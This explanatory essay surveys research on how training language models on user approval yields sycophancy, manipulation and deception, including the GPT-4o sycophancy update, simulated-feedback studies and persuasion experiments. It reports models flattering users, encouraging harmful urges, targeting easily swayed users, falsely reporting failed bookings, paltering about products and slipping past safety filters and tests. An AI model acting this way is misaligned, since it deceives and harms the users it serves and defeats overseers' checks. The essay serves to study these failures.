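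When optimization pressure is weak, only the average scores of agreeing replies and corrections matter. When it is strong, a few agreeing replies with very high scores can dominate M_agree, so training can increase agreement even if corrections score higher on average.

A reward model learns its scores from people's choices between an agreeing reply and a correction, but the type of reply that wins more often may score lower on average. The model converts the chance of winning a comparison into log-odds, so a rare but overwhelming defeat can outweigh many narrow wins. For example, if the agreeing reply wins 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairings, and 1% of the time in the tenth because it is obviously absurd, it wins 54% of comparisons overall. Its average log-odds are still slightly negative (about −0.09), so the learned score favours corrections on average. This assumes that the reward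 model can reproduce people's choices exactly.

To measure the gap in practice, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions on which a user had expressed a wrong belief or challenged the model's first answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger samples made agreement more common on these questions and rarer on the rest, so optimization amplified whichever tendency the reward model already had. This may explain why some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased when Sharma and colleagues optimized against Claude 2's reward model.

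Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who writes the question also rates the answer, because people tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs. They didn't test this. If they are right, training on users' ratings should produce more sycophancy than training on independent annotators' ratings.

Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than models whose judges' instructions played these values down. The researchers had deliberately chosen values likely to have this effect.

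### How people respond to flattery

An experiment can show whether flattery raises a chatbot's ratings and how it affects the person flattered. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how often 11 leading models take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post they chose, the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer that they were not at fault in 51% of these cases.

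Then 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half of them got a chatbot set up to affirm the user's actions. On a seven-point scale, these people rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's responses 9% higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the final version in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants.

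People gave more approval to the chatbot that left them with a less accurate view of their own behaviour, so a developer who trained on these ratings would reward that effect.

More flattery doesn't always earn higher ratings. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made four assistants from GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the fourth got no special instructions. When users repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the accurate assistant was right 81.9% of the time, the one without special instructions 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

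In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four assistants. In another, 198 people used one to get feedback on emails they had written. They found the accurate assistant less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But neither sycophantic assistant got significantly better ratings than the one without special instructions. The four also did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or how good the final emails were.

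The ordinary model may already have been agreeable enough to please most people. If so, training on ratings would make an honest model more agreeable but have little effect on one that was already agreeable. However, each study had about 50 people per assistant, so it could easily have missed small differences.

The kind of flattery also seems to matter. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people trusted a chatbot less if it seemed obsequious but more if it seemed excited, so obvious grovelling may lower approval where enthusiasm would raise it. Warning people about sycophancy doesn't seem to protect them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) used measures much like those of Cheng and colleagues, including how right people felt and how willing they were to repair the relationship. The labels changed how people saw the chatbot but did not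 reduce its effect on them. This supports Klenk's doubt that disclosure is enough to end manipulation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o applied this incentive in a product that 500 million people used every week. The company began releasing it on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

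OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The second, published on 2 May, is more detailed. It describes several changes that OpenAI had tested separately and then combined, including fresher data, better use of the chatbot's memory of each user, and the new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

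Three of OpenAI's checks could have caught the problem before release:

- **Automated tests** of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of those required for a release measured sycophancy.
- **A trial with a small number of users** suggested that they liked the new model. In such trials OpenAI looks at thumbs-up ratings, preferences between two answers and how much people use the product. These are measures of approval too, so a model that had learned to win approval would naturally do well.
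- **Expert testers** talked to the model, and some thought it felt "slightly off", though they were mostly concerned about its tone and style.

OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The episode is the best evidence that developers can get this behaviour without wanting it, since OpenAI instructs its models in its published guidelines not to be sycophantic. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up ratings caused the problem. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It has not reported an experiment that removed only the new signal, and it also suspects that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

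OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to hold back a model that behaves badly, even if users like it. It also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would penalise flattery that people soon tire of, but it could also reward a chatbot for making people depend on it.

### Training a model on simulated thumbs-up ratings

Several months before the GPT-4o update, Williams and colleagues had studied in a controlled setting what training on users' ratings does. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters that its developer, Meta, had already trained to behave safely. They used language models to play the users. Each round of training had four steps:

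1. The model talked to simulated users, whose situations another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written in advance. There were about 128,000 of these.
2. The model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10 from that user's point of view.
3. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up, and the lowest-rated sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down.
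4. A method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which can learn from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs, made the model's replies more like the first group and less like the second.

The updated model then started the next round. There were four kinds of conversation:

| Setting | What the user brings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A harmful urge, such as gambling, violence or theft, that they want the chatbot to support | Encourage the urge |
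| Booking | A request for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, where the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Report a false success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Uncertainty about doing something risky for the first time, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
| Politics | A question that reveals the user's political views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |

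Before training, the model almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. The method had no special way of searching for harmful replies and relied on random variation in the model's replies. Even so, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets was considering selling medication from work to buy more. The trained model called the plan clever and suggested how to avoid getting caught.

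The researchers repeated the training with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, up to 27 billion parameters, and problematic behaviour again increased sharply. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, in which a model might gain more from changing the user gradually, but training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm. The main results therefore come from conversations of one or two turns, in which the model mostly exploited weaknesses the simulated users already had.

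### Singling out the users who can be swayed

Many people who tell a chatbot about a harmful urge want help resisting it and would give a bad rating to a reply that encouraged it. In a further experiment, Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of the therapy users swayable. The model received short notes about each user, as a chatbot with a memory might. The notes described swayable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

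Even when only 2% of users could be swayed, the model learned to encourage harmful urges in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. It gave opposite replies to two versions of the same person whose notes differed only in the character traits described.

An invented example shows why a small minority of swayable users is enough to produce manipulation. Suppose these users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 5, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and honest advice 8.

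| What the model does | Average rating if 2% of users are swayable |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Advises everyone honestly | 7.94 |
| Encourages only swayable users | 8.02 |

Encouraging everyone would sharply lower the model's ratings, so a model that couldn't tell users apart would learn to be honest. A model that can tell them apart gains four points in every conversation with a swayable user and loses nothing with other users. The developer would see the average rating rise by only 0.08 and would have little reason to suspect that anything had changed.

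The model learned to target swayable users even faster when the notes described them only as liking red and the others as liking blue. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the original model more careful. In another version, both groups began with identical messages, and the model could tell them apart only from the conversation itself. It then behaved harmfully with 75% of swayable users and 20% of the others, so the harm spread more widely when the model had poorer information about users.

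Commercial chatbots often have access to information about their users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. The models had not been further trained on the user's ratings, and such training could strengthen the effect.

### Tests and filters that failed

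Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on two of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and on a standard test for toxic language. The scores often did not change, even for models trained with only swayable users. The therapy model trained with 2% swayable users showed no difference from the original model. The tests ask general questions, such as quiz questions to which the user suggests a wrong answer, and contain few of the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

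Mixing ordinary safety training into each round didn't help much, even when it made up three quarters of the data. It did improve test scores, so a developer could have concluded that the model had become safer while it was still encouraging harmful urges.

The researchers also tried filtering the training data. GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and rejected harmful ones, so the trained model never learned from them as good examples. They tried four variants: a general instruction to look for harm, a list of principles, a five-point scale with a strict cut-off, and using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no variant worked consistently.

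In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from falsely reporting success. The model instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel to New York in such weather. The filter's input included the failed booking and instructions that hiding errors from the user was deceptive, but it still let many of these replies through. A user falsely told that a trip is booked will eventually find out, but one who has been talked out of the trip may never learn that the tool failed.

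The filter had another weakness in the therapy and political conversations. It removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model still became harmful. The model had learned from borderline conversations that passed the filter, and its behavior became more harmful than any one of them.

### Were the users too easy to sway?

The main objection to these experiments is that the researchers built the weaknesses that the model exploited. The booking tool always failed, and users who took a harmful risk had a good experience, which raised their later ratings. Language models played the users, and outside the advice conversations the user was a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same model the researchers were training. A model may be unusually good at pleasing a copy of itself. Real users rate only a small fraction of replies, often erratically, and commercial developers combine those ratings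 with other signals.

Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. They add that, given the 2% result, it can emerge even if most users can't be swayed. They also give reasons to expect imperfect ratings from real people, because people may like to hear that they are right, they rate a reply before its consequences appear, and they can't see everything the chatbot does. An experiment with real users would have meant repeatedly exposing people to models that were learning to harm them.

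The booking conversations are the least vulnerable to the objection, because anyone who can't see that the tool failed will tend to be pleased to hear that the booking succeeded, whether or not they are gullible. The therapy conversations depend much more on how the simulated users behave. The researchers cited the human study by Wen and colleagues as evidence that the effects carry over to people, but the later critique of that study's training weakens this support.

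*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, from one week in December 2025. A language model classified how likely each conversation was to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The risk of distorted beliefs was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the most common cause was sycophantic validation. In some of these conversations, the chatbot repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were secretly persecuting them. Users gave thumbs-up ratings more often than average to conversations with a higher potential for such distortions.

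So some real users do reward replies that may harm them, which was only an assumption in the reply to the objection. About one conversation in 300 also showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. That is below the 2% of swayable users in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, but they saw little sign of the targeting fading as they reduced the number of such users. It is less clear whether the targeting would survive commercial training, because strong signals for accuracy and safety might outweigh the ratings of so few people. OpenAI's main reward signal apparently outweighed user ratings in this way until the company changed the mix of signals.

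### Training for sales, votes and engagement

Companies and campaigns can also train models on other signs of approval, such as whether people buy, vote or click. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated this with two models of about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 different people, who compared two messages at a time and chose one. The audience saw only the messages, not the product description, biography or article behind them, so it could not check the facts.

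El and Zou trained the models to write more like the winning messages. In the more successful of their two methods, whose results are in the table, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked 1,024 new messages per task for false or harmful content. A gain of 5.9 points means that the trained model won 55.9% of contests against its earlier version, since two equal models would each win 50%.

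| Task and problem | Model | Gain in contests won | Share of messages with the problem, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | Qwen | +0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| | Llama | +5.9 points | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | +3.0 points | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| | Llama | +4.9 points | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | +7.5 points | 1.7% → 4.8% |
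| | Llama | +2.4 points | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The models had instructions to stay truthful, but problems increased in nine out of ten comparisons, which covered populist rhetoric and the encouragement of harmful behaviour as well as untruthfulness. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and more accurate. In one sales pitch, a trained model made up the detail that a watch case was silicone. In a post about a bombing, another raised the number of deaths from 78 to 80.

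The best-known figures from this work make the trade-off look larger and more uniform than it was. The summary pairs a 7.5% rise in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. Both numbers describe Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled from a very low level. For sales and elections, the summary pairs results from different models or training methods. For example, it lists a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% increase in misrepresentation, but the method that produced that gain increased misrepresentation by 5.7% in relative terms.

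El and Zou also asked people to choose between Llama's sales pitches from before and after training. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), so the gain in approval extended beyond the simulated audience. False claims can explain very little of this gain, because misrepresentation rose by only about 0.3 percentage points. Most of the gain must have come from better or more appealing writing, and false claims increased too because the audience could not penalise them. Still, about 3,200 more pitches in every million would mislead customers than before training.

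## Superstimuli and persuasive messages found by search

The models in these experiments became a few points better at winning over an audience. A stronger worry is that search can find things people respond to more than anything they meet in nature or ordinary conversation. Biologists have known of examples in animals since the 1930s.

### Eggs and beaks

The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen gave nesting birds artificial eggs. The Scientist's *Supernormal Stimuli* describes how birds that lay small, pale blue eggs with grey speckles preferred to sit on giant, bright blue plaster eggs with black polka dots. A superstimulus, or supernormal stimulus, is an artificial stimulus, such as these plaster eggs, that triggers a response more strongly than the natural thing the response is for.

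Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends tested which features of an egg matter to gulls. He made about 200 fake eggs, including square, glass and giant ones, and swapped them for real eggs in a colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, shape and size mattered to the gulls, but dots and colour made little difference. Herring gull chicks peck at the red patch on a parent's bill. In 1950 Tinbergen and a colleague, Perdeck, reported that the chicks pecked faster at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes at the tip than at a parent's bill.

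One plausible explanation is that these responses evolved only around natural objects. A preference for larger eggs does no harm while every egg in the colony is normal-sized, so natural selection doesn't remove it. Gao and colleagues traced over-optimization to a similar gap in the reward model's training data.

Retellings have made the gull work look neater than it was. In Tinbergen's original data on the colour of the beak patch, chicks preferred black to red. Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Tinbergen revisited* (2009) and got the same result. When they showed each colour equally often, which Tinbergen had not done, the chicks tended to peck more at red. Ten Cate also found that Tinbergen's later descriptions of the study had drifted from its data.

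Exaggerated signals can also fail. Earlier studies suggested that supernormal begging calls make parent birds bring more food. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (2025), researchers played the calls of cuckoo chicks to barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts. The swallows did not feed their young more often, and the males fed them less.

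Like the hoverfly's stripes, superstimuli can evolve without any planning. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant* reports that young rockfish reacted strongly and aggressively to a jellyfish's fluorescent lures, as one would expect if the lures were superstimuli.

### Images built to drive neurons

Baerends had to guess which features to exaggerate, but an algorithm can search for them. In 2019 the neuroscientists Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used an artificial neural network to design images for monkeys. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution* (2024), which reuses recordings of this kind, describes the procedure. Researchers recorded neurons in V4, an intermediate area of the visual system, while three macaques looked at 640 grey-scale pictures of objects. They then built a model to predict each neuron's response from the internal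 activity of an image-recognition network. Finally, they used an optimization procedure to generate pixel patterns that the model predicted would make a chosen neuron fire strongly.

The resulting images made neurons fire more than natural images did. The procedure only changed pixels to raise a predicted response, and the networks behind such models learn from more than a million labelled pictures, not from monkeys, according to Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*. But a neuron firing unusually fast for a tenth of a second doesn't show that the monkey preferred the image or misjudged anything.

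An algorithm can also search without the predictive model. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026) describes experiments that evolve images using a monkey neuron's firing rate as the score. It also notes that a single neuron may respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge, so the images that excite it need not show anything a person would recognise.

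Optimized images can also activate chosen regions of the human brain. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* (2023) modelled how eight people's brains had responded to photographs. The researchers used the model to pick, from 72,000 photographs, the 40 predicted to activate a given brain region most, and to synthesize new images for the same purpose. The measured activity matched the targets well. Picking the photographs this way is the same kind of selection as best-of-n sampling, with predicted brain response in place of approval.

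### Small changes that alter what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether optimized images also change what people report. In an online experiment, 119 people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine categories, such as dog, frog or crab. An algorithm had changed the pixels of many of the pictures step by step until a neural network misclassified them.

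The researchers limited how far a picture could change, measured as the square root of the sum of squared differences over all 150,528 pixel values, each between 0 and 1. The limit was 30, while two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 130. A change of 30 spread evenly alters each value by about 8% of its full range.

Picture alterations that fooled an ordinary network hardly affected people. But about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category when the alterations came from a "robustified" network, which had learned to classify correctly even when an algorithm altered its training pictures to fool it. When the algorithm aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The alterations were about as disruptive when people saw the pictures for longer, up to 0.8 seconds.

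The algorithm that produced the images received no human responses. The images worked on people because the robustified network shares some of their sensitivities, just as a reward model can share its evaluators' weaknesses. Making the network more robust removed the tricks that worked only on networks and left those that also worked on people. Developers who repair a reward model in the same way may be left with the weaknesses it shares with its human evaluators.

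These pictures aren't superstimuli, however. A person shown an ordinary photograph of a frog would very probably say "frog" more than 60% of the time, so the alterations were efficient but not stronger than a natural image. Whether the viewers were wrong is also debatable. The researchers counted any answer that differed from the original picture's label as an error, but a dog picture that has gained a frog's features does, in a sense, show a frog.

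### Siren worlds

Armstrong (2014), in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, asked what would happen if people searched through possible futures and chose the one that looked best to them. Some proposals for giving an AI system its goals involve a search of this kind. The argument has four steps:

1. A judge can inspect a future only by certain criteria, and these are much simpler than the future itself. Some terrible futures therefore pass the inspection. Armstrong calls them siren worlds, and first imagines that a malicious AI designs one.
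2. The designer is unnecessary. Siren worlds are among the possible futures whether or not anyone builds them, so a search through all futures will come across them.
3. Other futures conceal no particular evil but do everything possible to impress the judge. Armstrong calls these marketing worlds. A truly good future is unlikely to be one of them, because happy people don't spend their days proving to a possible observer that they are happy.
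4. The highest-scoring futures are therefore mostly marketing worlds. Different criteria produce a different ranking, but what comes out on top is again whatever suits the criteria best.

Armstrong supports the third step by comparing two powerful AIs. One looks after people who are happy and make their own choices, and the other controls human-like puppets that can act out any feeling convincingly. If an observer rates both worlds on a scale that both AIs know, only the second AI can adapt everything in its world to the scale.

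The remedy is to search less. A judge could accept any future that is good enough, take the first acceptable one, or choose only between realistic options. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions, for example, give about 33 million futures, probably too few to include a marketing world. Suppose that one future in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. A search through 10^110 futures would then find about ten billion acceptable ones, and the chance of finding a dangerous one would be only about one in ten billion.

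Several readers objected when Armstrong published the argument. One pointed out that nobody can simulate whole universes to inspect them. Armstrong replied that people might still ask an AI to simulate the consequences of its own choice, then approve or reject them after a brief look. The same reader asked why anyone would have an untrustworthy AI explore futures, since a trustworthy one could simply explain what is good. Armstrong took this as a further argument against relying on an AI that is restricted but not well-intentioned.

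A more serious objection is that the third step doesn't follow. The future that looks best may not be the best one, but that doesn't make it worse than a random acceptable future. If looking good and being good usually go together, a high score is still evidence that a future is good. The conclusion requires assuming that, at the top of the ranking, a future can look better only by being worse. Armstrong's examples make this plausible for a judge who sees a tiny part of an enormous world, but they don't prove it.

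Researchers can test the assumption for shorter outputs. A chatbot's reply persuades people partly through good arguments, so the most persuasive replies might also be the most accurate.

### Training chatbots to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured this for politics in three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot that argued for one side. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 issues. An AI model with web search checked 466,769 factual claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

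The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot used best-of-n sampling: it wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

The method moved participants' opinions by a further 2.3 points on average with two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 model, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gain for commercial models averaged only 0.6 points, perhaps because their replies vary less and so give the reward model less to choose from. Training a model to imitate successful conversations, without reward-model selection, made it more accurate but not significantly more persuasive.

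Selection by a reward model had less influence than some other factors. Telling the chatbot to use facts and evidence produced an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Outsiders can't tell which changes in OpenAI's training caused these differences, or whether anyone intended them.

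The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive conditions:

| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Factual claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

Someone talking to the most persuasive chatbot would therefore hear between six and seven inaccurate claims, instead of about one.

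The evidence suggests that falsehoods do not persuade better than facts. When the researchers told a model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims gave no extra advantage after controlling for the total number of claims. The models apparently persuaded people by making many claims, and they made more mistakes as they did so, which the reward did nothing to discourage.

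### Chatbots against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with increasingly skilled human persuaders. The models had not been trained specifically for persuasion and were only instructed to argue with information. The people they talked to were not told whether their partner was human.

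| Persuader | Average change in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | 13 to 14 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues and had eight hours of paid preparation. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them. Once the researchers allowed for chance, no debater or other persuader did better than the AI average. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. They gave about 21 pence more after talking to the AI, and about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser, than after a chat on another subject.

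The AI's advantage seems to come from how much text it can produce. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human reply length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

### A persuasive truth or a superstimulus?

A chatbot that makes 37 claims in 14 minutes exceeds the normal range of conversation, much as a giant egg exceeds the normal range of eggs. Whether it is a superstimulus depends on why making more claims persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little to the case, or that a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. In both cases, people would be responding to reasons in the ordinary way. They also suggest that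 people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, which would be closer to the gull's preference for size. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). This is worrying, but it doesn't show that people responded to mere quantity, because someone who weighs every argument carefully but can't check the facts during the conversation would also respond to true and false claims in the same way.

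A chatbot that argues for one side could mislead even if it states only facts, because it can leave out those that favour the other side. Still, someone who changes their mind because of accurate and relevant facts has learned something and may keep the new opinion after further study, whereas a gull gains nothing by sitting on a plaster egg.

The effects are also limited. Among people who initially opposed the position they heard, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders, so more than half of the opponents remained unconvinced. None of the experiments found a message that works on everyone. Tailoring arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

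Much of the effect fades. In 2025, 36% to 42% of the change in opinion remained after a month. In the later experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months. By then, the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable and the effect on donations had disappeared. Researchers don't yet know whether repeated conversations would sustain or add to the change.

Most people don't debate policy with a chatbot for fifteen minutes unless someone pays them. People's views of well-known candidates also seem harder to change than their views on policies. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports an experiment published in *Nature* in which a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris after about six minutes.

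These limits apply to the weak searches that researchers have tried. If a chatbot writes 12 candidate replies per turn, a trick that appears in one of every 1,000 replies would turn up in about 8% of seven-turn conversations. The algorithm that altered pictures took between 200 and 2,000 steps per image, depending on how much change was permitted, and at each step it could calculate exactly which pixels to adjust. Nobody can make that calculation for a human reader, so a search for persuasive text must rely on a model of people's reactions, which may be wrong. A stronger search with a better model might still find more powerful messages. The results with images make this more plausible, but viewers in those experiments saw each picture for less than a second, while people reading an argument have minutes to think and can ask questions.

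## Whether the trained model knows that it misleads

Counting a chatbot's false claims doesn't show whether the model behind it registers that they are false. A developer may have no wish to mislead anyone, and the trained model may still do something close to lying. Suppose a booking assistant tells a user that the booking went through, although the booking tool failed. The model could be in one of three states:

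- It is mistaken if it takes the booking to have succeeded, for instance because it misread the tool's output.
- It is indifferent if it represents the failure but would announce a success whatever the tool had returned.
- It is strategic if it announces a success because the user will then believe it.

Only the strategic model meets the stricter definitions of deception, such as Thormann's. The user is misinformed in every case, but the remedy differs. Better information would help a mistaken model, and a reward that depends on the truth would help an indifferent one. A strategic model might look for a way around that reward.

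### Evidence that could separate the states

| Evidence | Mistaken model | Indifferent model | Strategic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activity | No sign of the failure | Differs between failure and success | Differs between failure and success |
| Direct question about the booking | Wrong answer | Right answer | Right answer, unless a wrong one is useful |
| Reasoning written before the reply | Assumes the booking succeeded | Passes over the failure | Considers what the user will believe |
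| Reply to a user who can see the tool's output | Claims success | Claims success | Tells the truth or finds a better excuse |

A probe of the model's internal activity can at best rule out a mistake. If the activity differs between failed and successful bookings, the model has the information but may not use it when writing the reply. A probe that finds nothing is even harder to interpret, like the one Wen and colleagues tried on their programming model.

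A model that has learned to please people may also give a pleasing answer when asked about its own honesty. A better test is to change the evaluator and see whether the model's behaviour changes, but this can mislead too. The therapy model encouraged harmful urges only in users who were easily swayed. However, it was trained on both kinds of user, so it could have learned two habits and a cue for switching between them. A change in behaviour is good evidence of strategy only when the new evaluator is unlike those in training.

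### A measure of indifference to the truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit, in a 1986 essay, as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it, and a bullshitter doesn't. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned this idea into a measure for language models:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r(p, y)|

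Here p is the probability the model assigns to a statement being true, and y is 1 if it tells the user the statement is true and 0 if it tells them it is false. Their correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1. If the model's claims follow its beliefs, r is near 1 and the index is near 0. The index is also near 0 if the model always claims the opposite of what it believes, because r is then close to −1 and the formula ignores the sign. If the index is near 1, you can infer almost nothing about the model's beliefs from its claims.

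Liang and colleagues estimated p by asking the model a multiple-choice question and recording the probability it gave each answer. "Belief" therefore means the model's response to a direct question, and the measure does not involve looking inside the model.

In the main experiment, two Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters acted as shopping assistants. The assistant received a list of each product's features, while the customer saw only the prices and asked for one feature. The researchers varied whether the cheapest product had that feature, and compared each model before and after RLHF that rewarded customers' immediate satisfaction. The results for the larger model were as follows.

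| Assistant's information about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before RLHF | Claimed the product had it, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not listed | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The smaller model changed in much the same way. A measure of how closely its claims followed the facts, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. After RLHF, the models asserted a feature far more often even when they gave it a low probability. Liang and colleagues concluded that the models had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. This makes the mistaken state an unlikely explanation for most of the change.

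In one conversation, a customer wanted a television with an OLED screen, a type known for its deep blacks. Before RLHF, the assistant replied that two of the sets didn't list a screen type and the third wasn't OLED. After RLHF, it said that the first two could offer "deeper blacks" and more vibrant colours. Such answers became more common, as did paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. Paltering also harmed evaluators' purchasing decisions nearly twice as much after RLHF as before. A habit of mentioning only attractive features would be enough to produce paltering, although it looks calculated because it depends on leaving out the right facts.

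The index separates indifference from honest error better than it separates indifference from strategy. A seller who knows which televisions lack the feature, but tells every customer that theirs has it to make the sale, also makes claims that don't depend on the facts. Liang and colleagues describe their models as having "effective intent", which they judge by the outcomes a system prioritizes. The customers in their experiment could never check the product list, so the results can't show whether the assistant would have been more truthful with someone who could.

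### How models justify harmful replies

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If it is accurate, this reasoning is the most direct evidence available about their motives. Williams and colleagues trained one of their therapy models with users of whom 10% were swayable. They then gave it a hidden scratchpad and compared its reasoning about two versions of the same person with different character traits.

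When the model reasoned in a scratchpad, it almost never realised that it shouldn't encourage the harmful urge. It nearly always justified the encouragement as good for the user, even in cases the researchers had written to make that justification as implausible as possible. Sometimes it misread the user's situation to reach this conclusion. The model was often willing to manipulate or deceive people, supposedly for their own benefit. The traces rarely contained an openly harmful motive with no appeal to the user's welfare. When the researchers confronted the model about treating users differently, it either refused to continue or admitted to tailoring its replies.

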